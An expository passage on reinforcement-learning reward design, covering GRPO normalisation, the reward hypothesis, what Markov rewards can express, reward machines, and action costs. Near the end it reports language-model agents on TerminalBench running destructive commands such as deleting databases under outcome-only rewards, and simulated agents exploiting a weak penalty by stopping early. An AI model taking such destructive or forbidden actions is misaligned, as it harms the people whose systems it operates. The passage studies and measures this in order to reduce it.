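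This appears to have caused a real training failure. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) trained language models to answer a question only if their chance of being right was above a target p, stated in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −p/(1 − p), so answering has a positive expected reward only if that chance is above p. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time should answer at a target of 0.5, where the expected reward for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At a target of 0.9 it should abstain, because a wrong answer earns −9 and the expected reward for answering is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.

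Earlier researchers had tried this with GRPO and found that the model hardly responded to the target. He and colleagues found that most groups in such training contained only one or two different rewards, so the division removed nearly all information about the size of the penalty. They dropped the division and trained a 4-billion-parameter model that abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at a target of 0.9. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. When they put the division back, the model behaved almost the same at every target.

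Because the penalties kept their size, groups with high targets could now dominate the updates. To counter this, He and colleagues gradually scaled down all the rewards for high targets during training. They multiplied every reward for a given target by the same positive number, so the break-even point did not change.

The division also distorts training when the outcome is partly luck. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of an event, with a reward that is highest on average for the true probability. In a simulation, GRPO pushed predictions to 99% for events with a true probability above one half and to 1% for events below it. Once a model leans towards high predictions, the rewards for its predictions vary more when the event doesn't happen than when it does. GRPO then divides by a larger number when the event doesn't happen,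 which weakens the penalty for overconfidence.

The same problem appeared in a language model trained to predict the results of gene experiments. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was almost the same either way, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### When dividing helps

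In most reasoning tasks, a grader marks each answer right or wrong, so dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't hide the size of a penalty. It does affect how much the model learns from questions of different difficulty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions, and proposes a version of GRPO without it, called Dr. GRPO. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) also omits the division, because it would scale up a group with one right answer in eight about 1.5 times as much as a group with four, even though the first group's baseline depends on a single success.

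Bay and Yearick show that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update for a question is proportional to the group's standard deviation if one divides by it, and to its square if one doesn't. The standard deviation and its square are 0.33 and 0.11 for a group with one right answer in eight, and 0.5 and 0.25 for an evenly split group. The evenly split group therefore has more influence either way, but dividing narrows the relative gap.

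For large groups, dividing by the standard deviation amounts to maximising the average of 2 arcsin √p over all questions, where p is the chance of solving a question, instead of the average of p. This can change which of two policies is better. Raising one question from 50% to 60% adds more to the average success rate than raising another from 5% to 12%, but on the arcsine scale the first is a gain of 0.20 and the second a gain of 0.26.

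A designer might want that extra weight on hard questions. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 simplified questions, the average chance of solving the hardest quarter rose to 99% with the division and 88% without it. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also defends the division, as a way of adjusting the step size. When a model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds on a question, its success rate on that question changes smoothly with its parameters, so training can safely take a larger step. The paper's proof that this speeds up learning assumes that training on one question doesn't interfere with the others. In its experiments, dividing helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference for one with 7 billion.

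Dividing can also help when rewards vary in size for reasons that don't matter much. In *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026), the differences in reward within a group ranged from about 0.02, for paths that differed in accuracy by 10 centimetres, to 1, for differences of more than 5 metres. A group of nearly equal paths would have had little influence on training without the division, which improved the agent's performance.

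Whether to divide depends on what the differences in reward represent. If the designer chose the size of a penalty to make some gambles unattractive, dividing can undo that choice. If the size of the differences mostly reflects how hard a question is or how closely matched the attempts are, dividing may help the agent learn from small differences.

### Groups without reward differences

If every trajectory in a group has the same return, every advantage is 0. For example, four trips on the short route each return 4, and four immediate stops each return 0. Training on the returns from either group would not change the robot's behaviour, although the first group is much better than the second. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs either add a tiny number to it before dividing or set the advantages to 0 directly. The model's parameters may still change a little, because many versions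 of GRPO also penalise the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself.

If the model solves a question with probability p, a group of G answers is all right or all wrong with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, this is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to about 216,000 mathematics problems, using the success rates of a language model with 8 billion parameters. They estimated that 44% of groups of eight would give the model nothing to learn from. With groups of 64 the figure was still 17%, partly because the model's success rate was either 0% or 100% on 11% of the problems.

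The waste was similar in real training. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that rewards differed within only 46% of its groups. They then used a short trial run to find questions that the model was starting to solve sometimes, and trained mostly on those. The share of groups with differing rewards rose to 61%, and accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 39.5%. Dynamic sampling, a popular alternative that discards groups whose rewards are all the same and draws new ones, raised accuracy to 38.5% in their experiments.

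Discarding these groups leaves an unrepresentative sample. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Suppose a model solves a question 10% of the time, so a right answer scores 0.9 above the model's true average. Any group of eight with a right answer has a mean of at least 0.125, so GRPO's estimate before the division can't exceed 0.875. GRPO therefore gives too little credit for right answers to hard questions and, by the same reasoning, too little blame for wrong answers to easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias.

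A more detailed reward function can also separate trajectories that would otherwise tie. If the robot were rewarded only for arriving, with 10 points, four successful trips would tie, whatever happened to the rug. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, give the example of four attempts to fix a software bug that all fail the final test and so all score 0. A penalty for destructive commands and a bonus for running tests would give them different returns. But the agent would then learn from that group only to run tests and avoid destructive commands, since the final score still wouldn't show which attempt came closest to fixing the bug.

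## What a single reward number can and cannot express

A reward function determines how trajectories are ranked, but a designer usually starts with preferences between behaviours and needs a reward function that ranks them the same way. Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook, conjectured in 2004 that such a function always exists. According to his reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

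Bowling and colleagues point out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and every goal amounts to maximising a reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

As it stands, the hypothesis doesn't specify what a goal is or when a reward captures it. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A reward captures the goal if it ranks policies in the same order. One can then set out the hypothesis as an argument:

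1. Every goal is a set of preferences between gambles over histories.
2. These preferences satisfy five axioms.
3. If preferences satisfy the five axioms, some reward function ranks policies in the same order.
4. So some reward function captures every goal.

Bowling and colleagues prove the third step, so a critic has to reject the first or the second. The first is a choice about how to connect rewards to preferences. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language and preferences to their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing until one knows which behaviours it ranks above others. They consider Bowling and colleagues' choice natural, but only one of several.

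### The five axioms

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s work on decisions under uncertainty. With c = 1 and d = 2, the robot's short route, long route and immediate stop have returns of 4, 2 and 0. Suppose these numbers match what its owner wants.

Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, the owner either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she prefers the short route to the long one and the long one to stopping, she also prefers the short route to stopping, so her preferences can't form a cycle.

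Independence means that mixing each of two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, if you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same flip with a banana in place of the apple.

The owner ranks the long route between the short route and stopping. Continuity then requires a break-even probability p, at which the owner is indifferent between the long route for certain and a gamble that gives the short route with probability p and stopping otherwise. If the short route returns 4, the long route 2 and stopping 0, p is one half. Break-even probabilities turn an ordering into numbers. If p were 0.9 instead, the long route would be worth 3.6 on the same scale.

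These four axioms are enough to give every whole history a utility, u, whose expected value ranks all gambles correctly. The designer could then reward each step with the change in utility it brings. But that reward might depend on everything that happened before the step, so it need not be Markov.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. Suppose a fair coin decides which route the robot takes, and one of the routes begins with a wait that has a reward of −1. Without discounting, the axiom requires the owner not to care which route has the wait. The average return is 2.5 either way, (3 + 2)/2 if the short route has it and (4 + 1)/2 if the long route does. With discounting, the axiom requires that putting a step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t). If γ(t) is 0.9, putting the wait before both routes shrinks the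 short route's lead from 2 to 1.8, whatever the reward for the wait.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, such that

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t · h is the step t followed by the history h. The discount factor can differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues have also written the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They give an algorithm that recovers the reward and the discount factor from break-even points. For example, if one move has a utility of −1 and two moves in a row have a utility of −1.9, the discount factor for that move is 0.9.

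### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started from behaviour instead of axioms. They considered three ways in which a designer might define a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which may also leave gaps

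For each kind, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state.

Suppose a robot passes two doors in turn and leaves each one open or shut. Its owner wants exactly one door open and doesn't mind which. The state records only which door the robot is at. A Markov reward can therefore have four different values: x₁ for leaving the first door open, x₀ for shutting it, and y₁ and y₀ for the second door.

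| First door | Second door | Return | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Shut | x₁ + y₀ | Yes |
| Shut | Open | x₀ + y₁ | Yes |
| Open | Open | x₁ + y₁ | No |
| Shut | Shut | x₀ + y₀ | No |

The two wanted returns add up to x₀ + x₁ + y₀ + y₁, and so do the two unwanted ones. The wanted returns therefore can't both be higher than both unwanted ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies y₀ and y₁ by the same factor.

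Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom. The owner prefers the second door shut if the first is open, and open if the first is shut. The axiom allows an earlier step to weaken or cancel a later preference, but not to reverse it.

Abel and colleagues mention another task of this kind, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever it is. They also describe a task that no reward can express for a less interesting reason, which is that the designer prefers one policy to another because of what it would do in a state that neither ever reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so no reward can distinguish them, and it is hard to see why a designer would need a reward that did.

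Whether a suitable reward exists can also depend on whether the acceptable policies must all have equal returns or only higher returns than the unacceptable ones. Suppose the owner objects only to having both doors open. If the three acceptable outcomes must have equal returns, no reward works, because the unacceptable outcome will have the same return too. But if they only need higher returns, a reward of 1 for each shut door works, since it gives the acceptable outcomes returns of 2, 1 and 1 and the unacceptable one a return of 0.

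Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by generating random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures therefore aren't confined to specially built examples, but real designers don't choose acceptable policies at random, so we can infer little from the experiment about how often they will run into the problem.

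A designer can use algorithms from Abel and colleagues to construct a suitable reward for a task or find out that none exists. The algorithms run in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The designer needs to know which environment the agent will be in, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

### Goods that may not compare

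*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. It draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that things can be compared only in some respect. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but not simply greater. There may be no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

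Being unable to rank two options differs from being indifferent between them. Suppose the owner can't decide whether an hour of her time matters more than her grandmother's rug. If she were indifferent, saving one extra minute would make her choose the time. If the extra minute doesn't decide it, she hasn't ranked the two at all, which violates completeness.

A reward can agree with every comparison the owner makes, which is all that Abel and colleagues require when an ordering has gaps. But it also ranks the pairs she left open, and the robot will act on those rankings although they aren't hers. A defender of reward can reply that the robot has to take some route anyway, but she might have wanted it to ask her first, and the reward doesn't indicate when it should. *Three Dogmas* argues for knowing what scalar rewards rule out and being open to other ways of stating goals, not for giving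 up scalar rewards.

### Risk and limits on averages

The standard objection to independence is the economist Maurice Allais's paradox. Many people would rather have a million dollars for certain than a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million in the first to prefer the 11% chance of a million in the second.

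Bowling and colleagues respond to this sort of evidence by distinguishing goals from behaviour. People may choose inconsistently and still have goals they could state consistently.

That reply works less well for limits that engineers set on purpose. Suppose the owner tracks dirty rugs separately from the reward, so that the short route returns 6 and the long one 2. She wants the highest return that dirties at most half a rug per trip on average. The short route breaks the limit, so she prefers the long one. Now mix each route with an equal chance of stopping at once:

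| Option | Return | Dirty rugs | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6 | 1 | No |
| Long route | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Short route or stop, 50:50 | 3 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Long route or stop, 50:50 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Her preference has reversed, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a limit violates continuity. They conclude that such objectives don't always fit their definition of a goal. The theorem therefore still holds, but a common type of engineering specification may not count as a goal.

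### Several objectives

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further than the reward hypothesis and claimed that maximising reward could account for intelligence. For example, an agent rewarded for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. They added that a single number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

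Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted combinations can miss the solution one wants. Suppose a different house offers three routes, a move costs 1, and a dirty rug costs x:

| Route | Moves | Dirty rugs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 2 | 4 + 2x |
| Middle | 7 | 1 | 7 + x |
| Long | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The middle route is better than the short one only if x is above 3, and better than the long one only if x is below 1, so no value of x makes it the best. But an owner who is willing to clean one rug per trip but never two would choose it.

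This is a limitation of weighted sums, not of single numbers. If the first dirty rug costs 0.5 and the second costs 10, the routes cost 14.5, 7.5 and 8, and the middle one wins. The state may then have to record whether the robot has already dirtied a rug. If the owner cares only about averages, she has no reason to want the middle route, because tossing a coin to choose between the other two averages 6 moves and one dirty rug.

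A strict order of priority is harder to capture. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than anything safe. There is then no break-even point, so continuity fails. They build on the work of Melvin Hausner, who showed in the 1950s that preferences satisfying the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms still have utilities, but each utility may be a list of numbers. The list with the higher first number is preferred, and the second numbers matter only if the first are equal, as in alphabetical order. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the first number represents safety and the second represents everything else.

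A large penalty often leads to the same choice as a strict order of priority. Suppose a robot's short route returns 2 more than its long one but has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring somebody. Any penalty above 2 million for an injury makes the robot take the long route. But the designer has to know roughly how small the risks can be, because with a penalty just above 2 million the robot would still accept a one-in-a-billion risk for the same gain. With a strict order of priority she doesn't need to know this, but the robot would then give up any amount of reward for the slightest reduction in risk. If every route has a slightly different risk, risk alone will determine its choice.

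Some of Vamplew and colleagues' other arguments are more about design than expressiveness. An agent that receives separate rewards can learn about all of them at once and adapt quickly when priorities change, as the robot with successor features did when the rug became more expensive. It can also report which trade-off it made, so that people can correct it. These would be good reasons to keep objectives separate even if a single number could express every ranking.

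Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals have separate drives for food, water and company. They acknowledge that evolution selected only for reproduction yet produced animals with many drives, so an agent trained on a single reward might also develop several internal ones. They answer that building in several rewards from the start is more practical. They are probably right, but this answer means conceding that a single reward could be enough in principle.

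### Goals that depend on the past

The usual reply to the two-door example is to add information to the state. If the state at the second door includes whether the first is open, the designer can give a reward of 1 for leaving the second door in the opposite position from the first. This reward is Markov and expresses the task exactly.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the same method can split any score for whole trajectories into rewards for single steps, if each state records everything so far. Each step earns the score after it minus the score before it, so the intermediate scores cancel in the sum and only the final score remains. Abel and Ho cite recent work that uses a similar method for goals such as keeping a return within a given range.

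With a rich enough state, then, the reward hypothesis no longer needs the fifth axiom, but the number of states can grow very large. After 20 doors there are 2²⁰ possible records, about a million, and the agent would have to learn what to do after each of them. Abel and colleagues give this as a reason for studying Markov rewards. Most tasks need much less memory. To leave exactly one of 20 doors open, the robot only has to remember whether it has left none, one or more than one open so far.

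Another reply is to keep the state small and use several rewards instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives each step a list of rewards and sets a minimum for each total. For the two doors, leaving a door open could earn (1, −1) and shutting it (0, 0), with minimum totals of 1 and −1. The first minimum rules out leaving both doors shut, and the second rules out leaving both open.

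Miura proves that a list of rewards, each with a minimum expected total, can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy visits the same states and takes the same actions equally often as an unacceptable one. The list may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. Because the minimums apply to expected totals, a policy that acts randomly can meet all of them and still be unacceptable. For example, a robot's task might be to leave exactly one of two doors open, with minimums of one open door and one closed door. A robot that tosses a coin at each door meets both minimums on average but gets the task right only half the time.

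### Reward machines and temporal logic

A reward machine gives the agent a small memory for the events that matter to the reward. It has a finite number of states of its own, and it moves between them when particular events occur. Its current state determines which reward function applies. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, use the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine has four states:

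| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Steps on a decoration | Failed | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office | Done | 1 |
| Has coffee | Steps on a decoration | Failed | 0 |

After any other event, the machine stays where it is and gives no reward. "Done" and "Failed" are final.

Suppose the robot walks to the office, then to the coffee, and then back to the office. The first visit to the office earns nothing because the machine is still in "No coffee yet". Reaching the coffee also earns nothing, but it moves the machine to "Has coffee", so the second visit to the office earns 1. The reward for entering the office therefore depends on the past. But if the state consists of the robot's position and the machine's state, the reward is Markov again. A building with 100 squares would have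 400 such states, however long the robot's path is.

It can be easier to write the task as a formula and let a program build the machine. Linear temporal logic adds words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. With □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the core of the coffee task is

□ ¬decoration ∧ ◇(coffee ∧ ◇office)

This formula means that the robot never steps on a decoration, and that it eventually reaches the coffee and, at the same time or later, the office. Camacho and colleagues add a clause to stop the robot from collecting the reward twice. A program turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that accepts exactly the trajectories that satisfy the formula, and then attaches a reward to acceptance. In the worst case, the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, though Camacho and colleagues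 report that existing tools work well in practice.

A reward machine can also speed up learning. Camacho and colleagues use a version of Q-learning that stores separate action values for each machine state. After every move, the algorithm calculates what that move would have earned in each machine state and updates the values for every state. In three simulated worlds, this method learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning.

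A reward machine still needs a signal when the robot reaches the coffee, which is difficult to provide if the robot has only camera images. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses the case in which both the machine and the event labels are unknown and an algorithm has to infer them from the states an agent passes through.

### No formalism covers the others

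*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms for stating a task. For every pair, it checks whether one can express every ordering of policies that the other can, in every environment. Reward machines can express every ordering that ordinary Markov rewards can. But reward machines, temporal logic, long-run average reward and two further formalisms can each express an ordering that none of the other four can, so none of these five can replace the others.

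The differences come from how each formalism scores a policy. A temporal-logic formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so it can't strictly rank three outcomes that are each certain to happen, such as the robot's short route, long route and stop. But it can sharply separate policies that discounted rewards score almost equally. Suppose a robot moves about forever and steps on a decoration with probability one in a million per move. It will almost certainly step on one eventually, so it scores 0 on "never step on a decoration", while a robot that never steps on one scores 1. With a penalty of 1 per decoration and γ = 0.99, the expected returns of the two robots differ by only 0.0001. A reward machine has the same limitation, since a tiny change in the policy can change the policy's score only by a tiny amount.

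Long-run average reward can also make sharp distinctions, but it ignores one-off losses such as the broken vase. One of the two further formalisms applies a function to the expected return. It can express the goal of succeeding at least half the time, with no credit for doing better, whereas any score averaged over trajectories will favour a higher success rate. The other, regularised reinforcement learning, adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, for example to favour varied behaviour.

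Subramani and colleagues considered only memoryless policies and constant discount factors, so the comparison might be different for agents that remember their past. They also left open which of the more expressive formalisms are practical, though they suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive ones in general. For instance, a ranking of all policies can express any task, but an environment with 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion deterministic policies to rank.

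## Action costs and the behaviour they produce

A designer can easily add an action cost by subtracting a number from the reward whenever the agent acts, but the agent's response is harder to predict. A penalty meant to make the agent quicker may also make it careless, or make it do nothing.

### What a designer can charge for

A step cost charges the same amount for every action, like the c that the robot pays for each move. Other costs depend on how the agent acts. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, charge simulated pedestrians for energy. For each kilogram of body weight, a person walking at v metres per second uses about

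2.23 + 1.26v²

joules per second. The first term is the energy that the body uses at rest, so even standing still has a cost. Since a metre takes 1/v seconds to walk, it costs 2.23/v + 1.26v. This is 5.09 at 0.5 metres per second, 3.35 at 1.33 and 3.64 at 2. The cheapest speed, 1.33, is close to how fast people usually walk, although the formula contains no preferred speed. If the designer charged only for time, the agent would go as fast as it could, and if she charged only for effort, it would crawl.

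Designers of software agents often penalize each tool call, such as a web search. For language models, they can penalize each token, which is a word or part of a word. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes text generation as a Markov decision process in which each token is an action, so a penalty per token is a step cost.

Discounting can weaken such a penalty. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each token a reward of −(1 − γ), so a model with n tokens left to write has a return of −(1 − γⁿ). With γ = 0.999, this is −0.63 for 1,000 tokens, −0.993 for 5,000 and −0.99995 for 10,000. The second 5,000 tokens therefore lower the return by less than 0.01. This suits Zhang and colleagues, who use these returns to train a network to predict how much a model has left to write, but it would do little to discourage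 very long answers.

### Thresholds for the two routes

The robot's short route returns 10 − 4c − d, its long route 10 − 8c, and stopping at once 0. Comparing them in pairs gives three thresholds:

- The short route beats the long one if d < 4c.
- Stopping beats the long route if c > 1.25.
- Stopping beats the short route if 4c + d > 10.

The reward of 10 cancels out of the first comparison, so it affects only whether the trip is worth making, not which route is better. If the reward for arriving were 20, the long route would be worth taking at a step cost of up to 2.5, but the robot would still choose between the routes by comparing d with 4c.

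With d = 2, raising the step cost has the following effect:

| Step cost c | Short route | Long route | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7 | 8 | 0 | Long |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Short |
| 1.5 | 2 | −2 | 0 | Short |
| 2.5 | −2 | −10 | 0 | Stop |

If the owner thinks the robot is slow and keeps raising c, the robot starts to dirty the rug when c passes 0.5 and stops making trips when c passes 2. Raising c from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore changes the robot's choice, while raising it from 0.6 to 1.9 does not.

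All three thresholds meet at c = 1.25 and d = 5, where every option has a return of 0. If d is above 5, the short route is not best at any step cost, and raising c makes the robot switch directly from the long route to stopping.

### Rewarding the goal or charging for steps

Suppose there is no rug or stop button, and the designer only wants the robot to take the shortest route. She could give a reward of 1 for arriving, with discounting, or a reward of −1 for every move. Both make the shortest route best, but the robot may learn it much faster with one than the other.

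Koenig and Simmons (1993) compared a goal reward with a step penalty for Q-learning in deterministic environments, with all stored values starting at 0. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) summarises the result. With a goal reward, the stored values stay at 0 and give the agent no guidance until it happens to reach the goal, and the time it needs to get there can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a step penalty, an action's value falls below 0 once the agent has tried it, so untried actions look better and the agent tries them next. The number of steps needed then grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

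For example, suppose an agent must cross a row of 20 squares, and in each square one action moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start. If it chose at random, it would need about 2.1 million moves on average to get through. The number of actions times the square of the number of states is only 800.

This advantage depends on the starting values as well as the reward. At γ = 0.95, an endless penalty of 1 per step has a discounted total of −20. If the stored values started at −20 instead of 0, trying an action would leave its value at −20, and the agent would wander as aimlessly as it does with a goal reward.

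Sowerby and colleagues also compared action gaps, the differences in value between the best action and the second best. A small gap makes it easy for errors in the stored values to reverse the agent's choice. On a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, the smallest gaps were:

| Reward | Smallest action gap |
|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0.0024 |
| −1 per step | 0.0485 |
| Both | 0.0509 |

One can check these figures by considering a wasted move at the start of the chain. With the penalty, the wasted move adds one more step at the end of the trip, and the discounted penalty for that step is 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485. With the goal reward, the wasted move delays a reward whose discounted value is already 0.0485, which reduces it by another 5%, or 0.0024.

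In their experiment, Q-learning was slower with the goal reward alone than with either of the others. The gap can't fully explain this, because a goal reward of 20 would have the same gap as the penalty but would still give the agent no guidance before its first success.

The exact sizes of the rewards mattered less in another test, on a small grid with a goal and a lava pit. The usual rewards are −0.04 per step, 1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. Sowerby and colleagues used an optimisation method to find better ones: −0.0223, 0.6119 and −1. With these, the agent preferred the correct action at 88,364 of 100,000 steps, up from 83,666.

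A step penalty doesn't guide every learning method this way. GRPO compares attempts within a group, and attempts that all run until the time limit receive the same total penalty. The penalty therefore gives GRPO no basis for preferring one attempt over another until one of them reaches the goal.

### Ending early and never finishing

Adding a constant to every step's reward can change the ranking of trajectories, because longer trajectories include the constant more times, whereas adding a constant to every return leaves the ranking unchanged. If the robot gained 1 for each move instead of losing 1, its short route would return 12 and its long route 18. If it could also wander forever, doing so would return 20 at γ = 0.95, more than the discounted return of either route, so it would never arrive.

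*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two test environments that differ only in the sign of the reward. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. It should keep moving back and forth in the environment where every step gives a reward of 1, and end the episode immediately in the one where every step gives −1.

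They used these environments to test methods that learn from an expert's demonstrations. Two implementations of one such method, generative adversarial imitation learning, matched the expert when steps earned 1 but did worse than random when steps earned −1. A third implementation succeeded only when steps earned −1. Many implementations wrongly assume that an ended episode has a value of 0. If the rewards they learn for ordinary steps are mostly positive, the agent prolongs the episode, and if they are mostly negative, it ends the episode early. An agent may therefore seem to have learned to survive, or to finish quickly, because the implementation has a bias that happens to suit the task.

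A time limit can also make inaction the best choice. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' work, a pedestrian walking 10 metres at the most energy-efficient speed takes 7.5 seconds and uses 33.5 units of energy. Standing still uses 2.23 units per second, so it uses less energy than walking if the episode ends within 15 seconds.

Simulated pedestrians trained to save energy stood still, even when they had enough time to reach the goal and were rewarded for reaching it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues scored them by energy used plus a penalty for unfinished trips, so lower scores were better. They scored 450 to 463 across five scenarios, compared with 58 to 95 for the best reward in each scenario. Early in training, an agent's random movements use energy but rarely take it to the goal, so it learns to move less. Discounting makes this worse, because the energy a slow walker wastes at the end of an episode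 has little effect on its decisions at the beginning. When the researchers first trained agents to walk to the goal and then switched to a reward based on energy alone, the agents kept walking without discounting but stopped with it.

In *Simulating, Fast and Slow*, Bakker, Massoli and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to tune designs, such as the position of an antenna. At each step, the agent could call a slow, accurate simulator at a cost of 1 or use a fast approximation at no cost. If this were the only cost, the best policy would be never to call the simulator, even if the agent then never reached the target. A penalty for not finishing can fix this.

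They therefore gave the agent a budget of L calls, and a penalty of (L − l) + 1 if it used l calls without reaching the target. Each call also costs 1, so every failure costs L + 1 in total. With a budget of 50, a success costs at most 50 and a failure always costs 51. An agent that gave up after 12 calls would incur a cost of 12 for the calls and 39 for failing. In the antenna task, the trained agents needed an average of seven or eight calls, compared with 23 for an earlier method that updated its approximation at every step.

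The size of the penalty also determines how much cost the agent will accept to finish. At c = 3 and d = 2, the robot's short route returns −4, so a penalty of 5 for stopping would make it set out. Raising the reward for arriving from 10 to 15 would have the same effect. Either change would be a mistake if the owner thinks the trip isn't worth that cost.

Agents can also exploit a penalty that is too small. In one version of the penalty, Kwiatkowski and colleagues penalised unfinished trips by the energy needed to walk the remaining distance in a straight line at the best speed. Walking through a crowd takes more energy than that, so an agent can get a higher reward by stopping partway and accepting the penalty. In training, the agents learned to approach the goal slowly and take the penalty when time ran out. Another version used each agent's own average speed towards the goal, so slower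 progress led to a larger penalty. It worked better, though fewer agents reached their goals than with the best reward.

### Penalties for forbidden actions

Designers may also want to penalise particular actions, whether or not they help with the task. Li and Shi consider an agent that makes phone calls for people. It shouldn't call outside business hours or keep calling somebody who doesn't answer, but a reward based only on results doesn't discourage either, and breaking such rules may even help the agent succeed.

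The RLVP method has two reward channels. The first is the usual reward for the outcome. In the second, a program checks each action against fixed rules, subtracts a penalty if the action breaks one, and adds a credit if the action does something the rules require, such as checking a file before changing it. The penalty applies to the tokens of the offending action, so the agent doesn't have to work out which action broke the rule. RLVP normalises the two channels separately before adding them, so that neither dominates the total.

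Li and Shi tested the penalty on TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks by typing commands on a real system. The penalty was for destructive commands, such as deleting a database. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters five times with each reward:

| | Outcome and penalty | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
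| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The difference in tasks solved is within the variation between runs. The agent with the penalty also did more useful work, so it didn't avoid violations by doing nothing. But both agents failed about nine in ten tasks, so the experiment can't show whether a more capable agent would have to give up some success to follow the rules. In simpler simulated tasks, which models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters could solve, RLVP nearly eliminated violations while keeping success high. In those tasks, the full method also used credits and a few scripted demonstrations of good behaviour, and the penalty alone was unreliable.

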